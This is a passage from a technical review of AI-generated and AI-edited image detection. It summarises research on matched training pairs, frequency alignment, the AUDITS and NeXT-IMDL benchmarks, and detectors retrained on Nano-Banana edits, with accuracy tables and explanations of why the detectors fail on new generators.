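| Generated from a description of the photograph | 0.935 | 61.9% |
| Photograph encoded and decoded, without diffusion steps | 0.946 | 80.7% |
| Photograph regenerated with diffusion steps | 0.947 | 81.4% |
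| Encoded and decoded, with replaced objects | 0.955 | 83.9% |
| Regenerated, with objects replaced by the same category | 0.980 | 92.2% |
| Also with objects of other categories | 0.990 | 95.2% |
| Also with more noise, scaling and colour changes | 0.993 | 96.4% |

The first change raises balanced accuracy by almost 19 points but barely changes the AUC. The detector trained on images made from descriptions already gave most fakes higher scores than most photographs, but the usual threshold of 0.5 was poorly placed to separate them. With matched pairs, the same threshold worked much better on generators absent from training.

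The diffusion steps alone add only 0.7 points. That fits the earlier finding that encoding and decoding cause most of the background change in an inpainted photograph. But with replaced objects, the version with diffusion steps is more than 8 points better. Guillaro and colleagues found that the diffusion steps also leave traces at low frequencies.

The training images account for much of the gain. An existing detector, RINE, had a balanced accuracy of 65.0% after training on ProGAN images and 83.2% after training on B-Free's images. Matched pairs also seem to affect how much of a network should be retrained. With DINOv2 as the encoder, training only a linear layer on top of the fixed network gave 68.5%, while retraining the whole network gave 95.2%. Ojha and colleagues had found the opposite with CLIP and ProGAN images. Retraining may therefore be most harmful when the training set contains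 an easy shortcut or a single obvious mark, although the two studies also used different encoders.

On the ten test sets, B-Free's best competitor scored 75.6% and DIRE scored 53.7%. On 1,400 viral pictures, B-Free was around 92% accurate on copies posted many days after the original, while most competitors were below 70% after one day. Its weakness is that every training fake comes from one model, and Guillaro and colleagues expect it to fail on future generators that work in a completely different way.

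### Dual Data Alignment: matching the frequencies too

A regenerated picture can still differ from its photograph if the photograph was saved as a JPEG. JPEG compression removes much of the finest detail, and a diffusion model's decoder puts fine detail back. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, found that fakes made this way have more high-frequency content than the photographs. A detector trained on such pairs may learn to treat fine detail as a sign of a fake, and then miss a compressed fake.

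Their method makes each training fake in three steps:

1. The encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 reproduce a photograph. This removes differences in content and size but leaves the decoder's traces.
2. A program splits both pictures into wave patterns and copies the photograph's highest frequencies into the reproduction. If $P(u,v)$ and $R(u,v)$ are the strengths of the pattern with horizontal frequency $u$ and vertical frequency $v$ in the photograph and the reproduction, the new picture has

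$$A(u,v) = \begin{cases} P(u,v) & \text{if } u > T \text{ or } v > T,\\ R(u,v) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $T$ is a fixed threshold. This removes the surplus of fine detail.

3. The program mixes the new picture $x_A$ with the photograph $x_P$, pixel by pixel:

$$x = r\,x_P + (1-r)\,x_A.$$

It draws $r$ at random for each picture, up to a set limit. If $r$ is 0.2, a brightness of 100 in the photograph and 110 in the new picture give 108. This shrinks the remaining differences, so the detector has to respond to weaker traces.

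The second step can greatly reduce the share of reproductions a detector flags. SAFE, an existing detector that uses frequency traces, flagged 93% of plain reproductions but 0.5% of those in a test set of reproductions with the photographs' high frequencies.

Chen and colleagues trained the same network with and without the last two steps. The figures are balanced accuracies, except for EvalGEN, which contains only fakes, so its figure is recall:

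| Test set | Reproduction only | All three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GenImage, with fakes compressed at quality 96 | 86.2% | 95.5% |
| Synthbuster, nine generators | 85.2% | 94.6% |
| DRCT-2M, 16 versions of Stable Diffusion and related models | 95.8% | 97.4% |
| EvalGEN, five recent generators | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| Chameleon, pictures from the internet | 62.8% | 74.3% |

The second step discards some useful evidence, since unusual high frequencies can indicate a generator. But ordinary compression easily destroys that evidence, and the results suggest that a detector does better without depending on it. Chameleon remained difficult, which Chen and colleagues attribute to heavy processing of its authentic pictures.

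### Adding variety

*Community Forensics* (2024) relies on the number of generators instead. It retrains a whole network on 2.7 million images from thousands of generators and 2.7 million photographs. A mark that only one generator leaves does little to separate the classes in such a set. But using many generators doesn't remove a difference that all the fakes share. In the invented dataset above, the format rule would score just as well with a thousand generators, as long as all their images were PNG files.

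Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, argue that even one generator can produce far more variety than a normal training set contains. Their method, PROBE, searches a generator for realistic images that the current detector classifies as authentic, then trains the detector further on 20,000 of them along with photographs.

PROBE was tested on seven benchmarks, including GenImage with compressed fakes. A ResNet-50 trained on GenImage's Stable Diffusion v1.4 subset improved from an average balanced accuracy of 63.5% to 78.1%. A second and third round of searching added only 1.3 and 0.7 points. The improvement was uneven, and accuracy on BigGAN images stayed at chance.

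Most of the gain came from the choice of images rather than their number. On five of the benchmarks, extra images from ordinary use of the same generator added 4.6 points, while PROBE's images added 13.1. With the total number of images held fixed, searching more generators raised average accuracy on the seven benchmarks slightly, from 78.1% with one generator to 78.9% with two and 80.2% with three.

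The best PROBE detector started as a DINOv2 network trained on B-Free's matched pairs. It scored 87.4% before PROBE and 93.9% after. In the same comparison, B-Free itself scored 89.3% and the Dual Data Alignment detector 88.1%. Cao and colleagues decided when to stop training by measuring accuracy on all their datasets after each pass over the training data. If those datasets included the test sets, the scores are somewhat too high. Results also vary between papers. The Dual Data Alignment detector scored 91.7% on GenImage and 82.4% on Chameleon in this comparison, but 95.5% and 74.3% in its developers' own tests.

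### Which remedy has more support

The most direct comparison comes from Guillaro and colleagues, who trained one version of their network on D3, which has 9.2 million fakes from four generators, and another on their own matched fakes from one generator. Both versions had an AUC of 0.990 on the ten test sets, but balanced accuracy was 87.5% with D3 and 95.2% with the matched fakes. On images from the recent generator FLUX, balanced accuracy was 63.1% and 85.3%. The two versions ranked real and fake images equally well overall, but the decision threshold learned from matched fakes worked better on new images.

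Matching also helped when it reduced the amount of data, as in the experiments with GenImage. Variety seems to work best when added after matching. With matched pairs, B-Free added variety by replacing objects, which together with other augmentation raised accuracy from 81.4% to 96.4%. PROBE then improved a network trained on those pairs by 6.5 points. A test with four generators shows little about what thousands might do, so this evidence does not rule out that variety on the scale of *Community Forensics* could compensate for less careful matching.

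### GenImage in 2026

Many detectors now do very well on GenImage. *DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 detectors, nine of which had an average balanced accuracy above 90%. The highest scores were 98.5% for LOTA and 96.8% for both PROBE and DINO-Det.

The format shortcut may still inflate some of these scores. SAFE scores 95.6% in this list, but Chen and colleagues measured 50.3% when they compressed GenImage's fakes to match its photographs. The listed scores for PROBE and Dual Data Alignment are the same as those their developers reported with compressed fakes. The list therefore probably mixes results from the original and corrected versions of the test. PROBE and Dual Data Alignment exceed 90% even on the corrected version, which leaves little room to measure further progress there.

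A high score on GenImage is also weak evidence that a detector works on current generators, because all of the dataset's images date from 2023 or earlier. Jiang and colleagues tested the released detectors on FakeBench, a set of images from seven recent generators, including GPT-Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. Average accuracy was 70.6% for PROBE, 67.7% for Dual Data Alignment and 52.7% for B-Free. B-Free classified about nine in ten photographs correctly but detected fewer than 1% of the images from GPT-Image 2 and Nano Banana 2.

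Training on newer images helped B-Free's network with newer generators but made it worse on pictures from the internet. After training on 24,000 photographs and images from the recent generator Qwen-Image, the network reached 91.8% on FakeBench. Its average on eight sets of internet pictures was 54.5%, compared with 88.6% for the version trained on matched pairs.

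## Changing the editing tool or the photo source: the AUDITS benchmark

Researchers usually measure how well a detector of edited photographs generalises by training it on one dataset and testing it on another. The second dataset normally has different editing tools and different photographs, so a lower score does not show which change caused the drop. Developers need to know the cause to decide whether the training data needs edits from more tools or photographs from more sources.

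*Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization* (Nichols, Appapogu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AUDITS, a benchmark that changes the editing tool and the photo source separately. Of its 530,640 images, about 312,000 come from news photographs published by the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post, and about 219,000 come from COCO, the collection of everyday scenes. The researchers applied the same eleven diffusion-based techniques to both sources. Nine replace an object with another of the same kind (one cat with another, for example), one removes an object, and one inserts an object. The researchers trained detectors on some of the techniques and kept the others for testing.

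### Pixels that change outside the mask

Many of these tools also alter pixels outside the mask, for example to match colours or lighting, so a detector can be scored as wrong for marking a real change. Pasting the edited region back into the original photograph would avoid this, but Nichols and colleagues rejected that option because most users keep the tool's output as it is.

Instead, they compare every pixel outside the mask with the original photograph. If $O_c$ and $E_c$ are the original and edited values of colour $c$, the difference is

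$$D = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c \in \{R,G,B\}} (O_c - E_c)^2.$$

A pixel with $D$ above 0.0025 counts as ambiguous. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that is a change of 0.05 in each colour, or about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Ambiguous pixels still count as authentic, but with half the weight. Suppose a mask covers 1,000 pixels, and a detector marks all of them plus 400 ambiguous ones. Its precision is then 1,000 / 1,200, or 83%, instead of the 71% it would be at full weight. A whole-image trace is often much fainter than this threshold, so a detector that responds to one may still be penalised at full weight for the authentic pixels it marks.

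### The cost of each change

The table gives pixel-level AUC on edited news photographs. "New source" means the detector was trained on COCO. MMFusion and PSCC-Net are specialised detectors of edited photographs, EVP is a general method for segmenting faint structures in images, and SIDA uses a multimodal language model.

| Detector | Same source, known tools | Same source, unseen tools | New source, known tools | New source, unseen tools |
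|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMFusion | 0.968 | 0.738 | 0.886 | 0.565 |
| PSCC-Net | 0.891 | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.457 |
| EVP | 0.932 | 0.816 | 0.744 | 0.635 |
| SIDA | 0.825 | 0.752 | 0.684 | 0.624 |

For MMFusion, unseen editing tools lowered the AUC by 0.23 and a new photo source lowered it by 0.08. Changing both lowered it by 0.40, more than the two separate falls combined, and left it not far above chance. A test that changed only one of them would therefore have overestimated performance on unfamiliar material.

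EVP and SIDA, by contrast, lost more from the new source than from the unseen tools. The size of the loss also depends on the direction of the source change. With known tools, MMFusion's AUC on COCO was 0.923 after training on news and 0.967 after training on COCO. (The paper's text describes the eight-point source effect as a fall in this direction, but its table shows it for training on COCO and testing on news.) EVP lost almost nothing when trained on news and tested on COCO, with an AUC of 0.858 instead of 0.859.

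Nichols and colleagues suggest that detectors learn to treat unfamiliarity in a photograph as a sign of editing. Their results for whole-image verdicts are consistent with this. PSCC-Net's AUC on news pictures was 0.690 after training on news but 0.407 after training on COCO, which means that the COCO-trained version gave authentic news photographs higher manipulation scores than edited ones more often than not.

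The scores in the table come from edited pictures only. When the researchers added authentic photographs and counted every pixel at full weight, MMFusion's AUC on news with known tools was 0.830 after training on news and 0.769 after training on COCO. The photo source still affected the score, but the detector looked much less accurate overall.

The comparison between photo sources is also imperfect, because part of the apparent effect of the photographs may come from the size and shape of the edits. About 47% of the edits in the news set cover at least a quarter of the picture, compared with about 18% in the COCO set. A segmentation model drew the masks for the news photographs, while the COCO masks came with the dataset.

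### Methods meant to help with new sources

Machine learning researchers have developed general methods for making networks work on unfamiliar kinds of data, known as domain-generalisation methods. One of them is weight averaging, which PairCLIP-SWA also uses. *SWAD* (2021) averages the weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$ from many steps of training into one set:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_t.$$

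*When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022) explains the reasoning behind averaging. Ordinary training often moves around a region of good weights but rarely reaches its centre, and the average of those weights lies closer to it. Suppose a network has a single weight, and any value from 2 to 6 works well on the training photographs. During training the weight passes through 2.2 and 5.7 and ends at 2.6, so the average is 3.5. If the good values for a new source run from 3 to 7, the average still works but the final weight does not.

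In AUDITS, averaging raised MMFusion's AUC on unseen editing tools in all four combinations of training and test photo sources, for example from 0.738 to 0.807 when both were news. But it lowered EVP's AUC in all four, for example from 0.816 to 0.773.

Nichols and colleagues tried three more methods on EVP. When the network was trained on COCO and tested on news photographs edited with known tools, all four methods helped, raising the AUC from 0.744 to between 0.776 and 0.842. When it was trained on news photographs and tested on COCO, three of the four made the results worse. None of them improved EVP on unseen tools in any combination. These methods aim to make a network less dependent on the kind of picture it is given, which may not help when the trace it has learned to detect is missing.

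### Other things that can change

*NeXT-IMDL* (2025) contains 558,269 images edited with 32 tools. It tests the effect of changing the tool, the type of edit, the kind of object edited or the size of the edit. The photographs come from a shared pool of three public collections, so the benchmark cannot measure the effect of a new photo source.

The best of its six localisers was MaskCLIP, which combines CLIP with a second pretrained network that is better at fine detail. In each row below, the test images stay the same and only the training data changes:

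| What changes | Test images | IoU, familiar training data | IoU, unfamiliar training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Objects removed with RORem | 0.334 | 0.108 (other removal tools) |
| Type of edit | Objects added with PowerPaint | 0.800 | 0.348 (removals) |
| Kind of object | Edited people | 0.391 | 0.184 (edited animals) |
| Size of edit | Largest edits | 0.633 | 0.012 (smallest edits) |

Only some of these tests change one thing at a time. The results list each tool under a single type of edit, so testing a new type seems to mean testing new tools too. The weakness on new kinds of object is more surprising, because a tool should leave similar traces whether it redraws a person or a dog. MaskCLIP had apparently learned to look for edited people or edited animals as well as for traces.

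The researchers also argue that removals are especially good training data, because there is no new object that could keep the network from learning the traces of the fill. Training on removals did transfer much better to additions than the reverse. MaskCLIP's IoU was between 0.123 and 0.348 on additions after training on removals, but at most 0.054 on removals after training on additions. But training on replacements worked even better for additions, with an IoU between 0.273 and 0.543.

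In a final test on commercial software, MaskCLIP trained on edits from one group of academic tools had an IoU of 0.480 on edits from the photo app Meitu and 0.180 on edits from Photoshop. When it was trained on another group, its IoU was 0.082 on Meitu edits and 0.139 on Photoshop edits. The choice of training tools can therefore matter as much as the choice of detector.

*GIFTBench* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the photo source fixed, taking all its photographs from one collection, ADE20K. Localisers trained on one family of edits, such as splices, and tested on another mostly missed the altered pixels and wrongly marked few authentic ones. This is expected when the manipulation changes but the authentic material stays familiar. Dou and colleagues caution that their tests are not strict one-variable experiments, because other properties of the edits can differ between groups.

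Their data also shows that training on varied edits can help. TruFor's average F1 on twelve outside datasets was 0.425 after training on CASIA v2 and 0.561 after training on GIFTBench. Most of the gain came from datasets of generative edits, such as AutoSplice, where F1 rose from 0.320 to 0.917. On NIST16, which contains older kinds of edits, F1 fell from 0.321 to 0.164.

### Changing whole datasets

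ForensicHub, the shared test system of Du and colleagues, covers more kinds of fake than any of these benchmarks, but it usually changes the source material and the editing method together. In one test, they trained detectors on altered documents from a single collection, DocTamper, and tested them on four others. FFDN, a detector designed for documents, had an average F1 of 0.813 on DocTamper and 0.301 on the other collections. PSCC-Net scored much lower than FFDN on DocTamper, at 0.425, but higher on the other collections, at 0.408. The test cannot show whether FFDN did worse because the documents were new or because they had been altered in new ways.

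Their face-swap test does measure the effect of compression separately. After training on lightly compressed FaceForensics++ videos, CAT-Net had an AUC of 0.986 on test videos with the same compression and 0.835 on strongly compressed versions, a drop of 0.15. On seven other face datasets, where the people, the swapping software and the processing may all differ, its AUC averaged 0.761.

Unlike narrower benchmarks, these broad tests can show whether a detector's design also works for another task. Du and colleagues tested detectors on GenImage and found that IML-ViT, which was designed for edited photographs, had an average AUC of 0.896. This was slightly higher than the 0.890 of DualNet, the best of the detectors designed for generated images.

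### Large edits

Detectors had high precision but very low recall on large edits in AUDITS. The pixels they marked as altered usually were, but they missed much of the altered area. Nichols and colleagues attribute this to a general bias towards labelling pixels authentic.

AUC was also generally higher on small edits than on large ones. The researchers attribute this to the large authentic area in pictures with small edits, which favours a detector with that bias. That would explain high accuracy, but AUC compares the scores of altered and authentic pixels regardless of how many there are of each. The scores must also have separated the two less well when edits were large.

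The sizes of the edits in the training data probably contribute. In NeXT-IMDL, MaskCLIP almost completely failed on the largest edits after training on the smallest, and the reverse was nearly as bad, with an IoU of 0.072. Training on medium-sized edits gave more even results, with an IoU of 0.208 on the smallest edits and 0.198 on the largest. Small edits make up most of both parts of AUDITS, so it provides few training examples in which most of the picture is altered.

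### Edits that look wrong

Nichols and colleagues also tested whether detectors find crude edits more easily. They showed each of 4,950 pictures to three online workers, pointed out an object in it and asked whether the object looked realistic. They discarded answers from workers who could not see the object, then used majority votes to label 1,905 pictures as high-quality and 1,507 as low-quality.

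Detectors did about equally well on low-quality and high-quality edits. When EVP was trained and tested on news photographs, its AUC was 0.809 on low-quality edits and 0.807 on high-quality ones. On COCO the figures were 0.903 and 0.880, one of the largest differences. Nichols and colleagues point out that users would lose trust in a detector that missed obvious edits. The two groups of edits contained different photographs and objects, which could have hidden a small effect of quality.

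*Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (Zhuang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed those differences by using matched pairs. For each of 6,500 photographs, a prompt-based editor replaced the same object twice, once with something ordinary and once with something impossible or out of place. One picture might show a normal cat and the other a cat with an extra head. The researchers kept a pair only if the two altered regions overlapped enough.

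The researchers tested nine localisers on photographs from three collections. In 26 of the 27 comparisons, average IoU was lower on ordinary-looking edits than on strange ones. On COCO photographs, for example, ObjectFormer scored 0.186 on ordinary edits and 0.221 on strange ones. The difference remained in 25 comparisons when the researchers used only pairs in which the pixels had changed by similar amounts.

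Three experts then checked 500 pairs and saw the intended oddity in 372 of them. On those pairs, all nine localisers did better on the strange edit. On the other 128, where the editor had failed to produce the oddity, six of the nine did better on the ordinary edit. This is good evidence that the localisers respond to what a picture shows as well as to traces of editing.

The two results are compatible because the workers in the AUDITS survey judged whether an object looked realistic, while Zhuang and colleagues changed whether it made sense in the scene. An unconvincing texture may help a detector very little, while something that makes no sense, such as a second head, helps somewhat. The gain is small compared with the overall failure. Even on strange edits, no localiser averaged an IoU above 0.29 on any of the three collections.

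A detector that responds to strange content could also flag genuine photographs. Zhuang and colleagues collected 500 unedited photographs that look odd because of perspective or overlapping objects. Depending on the localiser, 1.8% to 100% of them had at least one pixel marked as altered. They did not report the same figures for ordinary photographs, so it is unclear how many of these false alarms the odd content caused.

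## Prompt-based edits: detectors trained on Nano-Banana images

TruFor and similar detectors look for a contrast between an edited region and its surroundings. A prompt-based editor regenerates the whole image, including the parts it was not asked to change, so it leaves no seam around the edit. It can, however, leave a trace across the whole image. *Seeing the Edit* tests whether detectors can learn to recognise such edits, and what they respond to when they do.

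### Building the dataset

The edits come from Pico-Banana-400K, a dataset meant for training image-editing models. Each entry has a photograph from Open Images, a written instruction, and the result from Nano-Banana, Google's prompt-based editor. The instructions cover 35 kinds of edit, such as removing an object, changing a person's age or translating a sign. After discarding files that failed, the researchers had 253,212 edits and 171,142 authentic photographs. Their main experiments use the 106,274 edits that change an object, a person, some text or the background. The remaining edits affect the whole picture, for example its lighting or style.

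The researchers put all edits of the same photograph in one part of the dataset, so no scene appears in both training and testing. They also kept four kinds of edit out of training. They made the masks automatically by comparing each edit with its source photograph. In a sample of the masks, human reviewers rated a third acceptable and half partly acceptable.

Nano-Banana saves PNG files in a few fixed sizes, while Open Images has JPEGs in many sizes. A detector could therefore have separated the two classes by file format and image size, as in GenImage. To prevent this, a program cropped each authentic photograph to a size drawn from those of the edits and shrank all images by a random 5% to 25%. It compressed the edits once as JPEGs to imitate camera files, then applied the same final compression to both classes.

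Before training any detector, the researchers checked whether simple classifiers could separate the classes using only file format, dimensions, bytes per pixel and compression settings. The AUC was at most 0.54, just under their limit of 0.55.

The authentic and edited test images still differed slightly in their processing. Most authentic photographs had been enlarged at some point, while every edit had been reduced. When the researchers processed 480 edits and their source photographs identically, the AUC of a retrained TruFor fell from 0.993 to 0.967, so most of its performance did not depend on this difference.

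### Near-perfect scores on one editor

The researchers first tested 13 existing detectors and multimodal language models without retraining. The best, SIDA, had an AUC of 0.580, and TruFor had 0.473. These scores are so close to chance that different thresholds would not have helped much. At the thresholds used, SIDA flagged 3% of edits and 1% of authentic photographs. PIM, a detector that looks for breaks in colour interpolation, flagged 94% of edits and 89% of authentic photographs.

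They then retrained TruFor, PIM and MVSS-Net, which uses noise and edges, on 10,000 Nano-Banana edits, each paired with its source photograph. They also trained a small multimodal language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to write a verdict and draw boxes around the edited regions. The table shows AUCs after training:

| Test images | TruFor | MVSS-Net | PIM | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-Banana, kinds of edit in training | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.931 |
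| Nano-Banana, three kinds not in training | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.913 |
| 390 photographs edited by Nano-Banana | 0.941 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 0.788 |
| The same 390 edited by Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.412 | 0.690 | 0.703 | 0.669 |
| Other photographs edited by DALL-E 2 | 0.474 | 0.555 | 0.546 | 0.480 |

The detectors handled new kinds of edit almost as well as familiar ones, but they missed most edits made by a new editing model. For the fourth row, the researchers gave Qwen-Image-Edit the same photographs and instructions that Nano-Banana had received, then processed all versions together. At their usual thresholds, the three retrained forensic detectors flagged only 2% to 43% of the Qwen edits.

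The detectors were also much worse at locating edits than at telling whether an image had been edited. MVSS-Net classified essentially every Nano-Banana test image correctly, but its average IoU was only 0.352. When the language model flagged an edit, it usually drew one box around the entire picture. It flagged 58.5% of the edits that the labelling software had marked as leaving no visible evidence, compared with 60.3% of the others.

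A further test covered 18 other editors. Over all 18 combined, the models trained on Nano-Banana had AUCs from 0.448 to 0.596. The clearest exception was MVSS-Net on Nano Banana Pro, a later editor in the same family, with an AUC of 0.846. It still flagged only 18% of those edits, because its threshold did not suit the newer editor.

More training data from Nano-Banana did little to close the gap. Training on five times as many edits raised the language model's AUC from 0.931 to 0.966 on Nano-Banana and from 0.669 to 0.721 on Qwen-Image-Edit, but lowered it on DALL-E 2. Adding 1,355 pairs from seven other editors gave an AUC about 0.05 higher on eleven further editors than adding the same number of Nano-Banana pairs, but it did not exceed 0.63 on any group of those eleven.

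In *ManipShield* (2025), Xu, Duan and colleagues report that training on many editors from the start gives better results. They trained detectors on edits from 21 openly available models and tested them on four editors not used in training, including Nano-Banana and GPT-Image. Their own detector, also based on a multimodal language model, was about 97% accurate on familiar editors and 81% to 83% accurate on the new ones. PSCC-Net, trained on the same collection, fell from around 90% to between 57% and 66%. Training on more editors and using a stronger model can therefore help, but detectors are still considerably less accurate on unfamiliar editors.

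### The trace test

The failure on other editors suggests that the retrained detectors had learned to recognise Nano-Banana. The researchers tested this directly with 630 edits and their source photographs. For each edit they made three more pictures:

- **Edit undone:** Nano-Banana's output, with the original pixels put back wherever the picture had visibly changed. The requested change is gone, but the editor has redrawn everything else.
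- **Edit alone:** the source photograph, with only the changed region taken from Nano-Banana's output.
- **Seam only:** the source photograph, with the same region taken from a copy of itself that had been resized and compressed like an edit. This shows whether joining two pictures is enough to trigger the detector.

All versions went through the same resizing and compression. The table shows how well each detector separated them from the source photographs, as AUCs:

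| Detector | Full edit | Edit undone | Edit alone | Seam only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor, retrained | 0.964 | 0.824 | 0.719 | 0.490 |
| MVSS-Net, retrained | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.921 | 0.507 |
| Language model, retrained | 0.880 | 0.699 | 0.638 | 0.532 |
| TruFor, original | 0.486 | 0.521 | 0.504 | 0.497 |

The retrained TruFor had an AUC of 0.824 on the "edit undone" pictures, higher than on pictures that contained only the edit. If it detected only the requested change, it could not tell the "edit undone" pictures from authentic photographs, and its AUC would be near 0.5. Apart from a possible seam, which had almost no effect, these pictures differ from the source photographs only in the areas that Nano-Banana redrew without being asked to change them. The detector must therefore be responding to the trace the editor left in those areas.

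The "edit alone" scores do not show that the detectors recognise the content of an edit either, because Nano-Banana drew those pixels too. Area may partly explain why the score is higher with the edit undone (0.824) than with the edit alone (0.719). Most edits cover less than half the picture, so undoing an edit leaves more of Nano-Banana's pixels than copying it out does. The high score with the edit undone is therefore stronger evidence than the difference between the two scores.

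The retrained TruFor also marked 17.0% of the unchanged pixels far from an edit as altered, compared with 7.4% for the original. Although it was trained only on edits to particular regions, it had an AUC of 0.967 on edits to the whole picture, such as changes of season or style. Both results would be explained if Nano-Banana leaves a trace regardless of the instruction. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* provides independent evidence from inpainted photographs that many detectors rely on whole-image traces.

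The researchers tried to correct this behaviour in the language model by adding 3,000 training pairs in which the picture with the edit undone was labelled authentic. The model's AUC on such pictures barely changed, from 0.699 to 0.691.

### The watermark or the redrawing

Google adds an invisible watermark, SynthID, to Nano-Banana's output. The retrained detectors may have learned to recognise this watermark, traces left by the redrawing process, or both.

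An image editor can leave a trace that detectors learn even if it adds no watermark. The researchers retrained TruFor and MVSS-Net on 450 edits from a version of Qwen-Image-Edit that adds none. On Qwen pictures with the edit undone, the AUC was 0.634 for TruFor and 0.612 for MVSS-Net. When the detectors were instead trained and tested on Nano-Banana's versions of the photographs, the AUCs were 0.654 and 0.706. Nano-Banana's trace was therefore somewhat easier to learn, at least for MVSS-Net, but the experiment cannot show whether the watermark was the reason.

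The two detectors also seem to use different cues. SynthID was designed to survive common processing. When the researchers halved the width and height of the pictures with the edit undone, TruFor's AUC fell from 0.824 to 0.573, so it probably was not detecting the watermark the way Google's software does. MVSS-Net's AUC stayed at 0.977, which would fit either a watermark or a trace of redrawing that survives resizing. The researchers could not decode SynthID to check whether it had survived, so its role is still unclear.

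### Writing reasons before the verdict

Users cannot tell from a verdict what an editor changed, and the detectors' maps often showed the changes poorly. The researchers therefore also trained the language model to explain its verdicts.

To make example explanations, the researchers gave a larger model the source photograph, the edit and the instruction, and had it describe visible signs of editing. A second model checked these claims using only the edited picture, and a program dropped any that the second model could not confirm. Even after this filtering, human reviewers rated 82% of the explanations at least partly acceptable but only 19% fully acceptable, mostly because of overly specific claims about texture, lighting or edges.

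The order of the answer had a large effect on detection:

| What the model learned to write | AUC |
|---|---|
| Verdict and boxes | 0.931 |
| Verdict, boxes, kind of edit and likely purpose | 0.927 |
| Reasons first, then all of the above | 0.531 |
| The same, without box coordinates in the reasons | 0.577 |
| All of the above first, then reasons | 0.653 |
| The same, with more weight on the answer in training | 0.872 |

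A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. The model wrote its reasons before its verdict, and the first reason largely determined the verdict. If that reason included the coordinates of a box, the verdict was "edited" 96.5% of the time. If not, it was "authentic" 98.9% of the time. The first reason included a box for only 19.8% of edits, so the model missed most of them.

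This also explains why the AUC was so low. The reasons-first model was almost completely certain of every verdict, so its scores took practically two values, one for "edited" and one for "authentic". When a score has only two values, the AUC equals balanced accuracy:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{r + (1-f)}{2},$$

where $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate. With $r = 0.203$ and $f = 0.131$, this gives 0.536, close to the measured 0.531. The pictures themselves contained enough information for a better result. Among those that the reasons-first model called authentic, the model that wrote only a verdict and boxes separated edits from photographs with an AUC of 0.927.

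Putting the verdict first solved only part of the problem, probably because long explanations left the verdict little weight in the training loss, which is averaged over all tokens. The verdict is one token in about 41 when the model writes only boxes after it, but one in 288 when it also writes reasons, so its share of the loss falls from 2.4% to 0.35%. Giving the verdict half of the total weight raised the AUC from 0.653 to 0.872, but that run also changed how the loss was averaged over examples, which may explain part of the gain. At its usual threshold, the resulting model still detected only 28% of edits.

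In the reasons-first model, the explanation does influence the verdict. When the researchers removed the region the model had cited and asked again, its verdict on edited images changed from "edited" to "authentic" 77% of the time, compared with 37% when they removed a random region of the same shape. The pattern was similar when the original verdict was a false alarm. When they gave the model reasons it had written for a different photograph, its verdict followed those reasons every time. An explanation can therefore be faithful to how the model reached its verdict and still describe evidence that is not in the picture.

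Predicting the purpose of an edit was harder still. On familiar kinds of edit, the model's predictions matched the dataset's labels 64.2% of the time, compared with 58.6% for always answering "aesthetic". On new kinds, they matched 51.2% of the time, well below the 79.2% for always answering "aesthetic".

### Localised edits in DailyBench

Jiang and colleagues tested whether detectors of generated images can catch edits to a single object. They used six editors, including two from 2026, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image 2. For most of the edits, a program chose an object for the editor to remove or replace, with a bounding box covering 2% to 30% of the photograph. FLUX-Fill worked inside a mask, while the other five received only a written instruction.

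None of the 17 detectors did well across all editors. The table shows the balanced accuracy of four of them on the object edits:

| Editor | PROBE | Dual Data Alignment | B-Free | ForgeLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-Fill | 62.9% | 54.8% | 64.0% | 50.0% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 65.5% | 62.3% | 63.6% | 50.1% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 91.5% | 89.2% | 80.0% | 51.9% |
| Step1X-Edit | 61.8% | 62.9% | 64.6% | 51.2% |
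| Nano Banana 2 | 69.6% | 62.5% | 45.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-Image 2 | 82.5% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 93.5% |

PROBE had the highest average, 70.8%, when the researchers also included a set of FLUX-Fill edits in random rectangles. The figures for the two 2026 editors are less certain than the others because they are based on only 383 and 438 edits.

Local edits may be hard to detect because most of the photograph keeps its natural content, as Jiang and colleagues suggest, but this cannot explain the large differences between editors. The five prompt-based editors received the same two kinds of instruction for photographs from one collection, yet PROBE's recall ranged from 34% on Step1X-Edit to 94% on Qwen-Image-Edit. ForgeLens detected 87% of GPT-Image 2's edits without a false alarm, but only 7% of Nano Banana 2's. These differences are consistent with the detectors recognising the traces of some editors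 and not others, although the edited photographs were not exactly the same for each editor.

Some detectors also had a badly placed threshold. The detector Aligned flagged only 29% of Nano Banana 2's edits, but its average precision was 95.7%, compared with about 63% for random scores.

Detectors trained on newer generated images still performed poorly on localised edits. Jiang and colleagues retrained 14 of the detectors on pictures that Qwen-Image had generated from scratch. The best then reached 96.0% on fully generated images from recent models, but none averaged more than 63.2% on the localised edits.

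## Generated video: the GenVideo training set

A generated video gives a detector many frames to examine instead of a single image. It also shows movement, which a generator may get wrong. But video is usually heavily compressed, which removes many of the fine traces that detectors of generated images rely on.

### What compression removes

The widely used video format H.264 stores only some frames, called I-frames, as complete pictures and predicts the others from nearby frames. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the encoder divides a frame into 16-by-16-pixel blocks and finds the best match for each block in another frame. The encoder then stores mainly the offset between the two blocks, called a motion vector, and what has changed. A P-frame depends on an earlier frame, and a B-frame depends on both an earlier and a later one.

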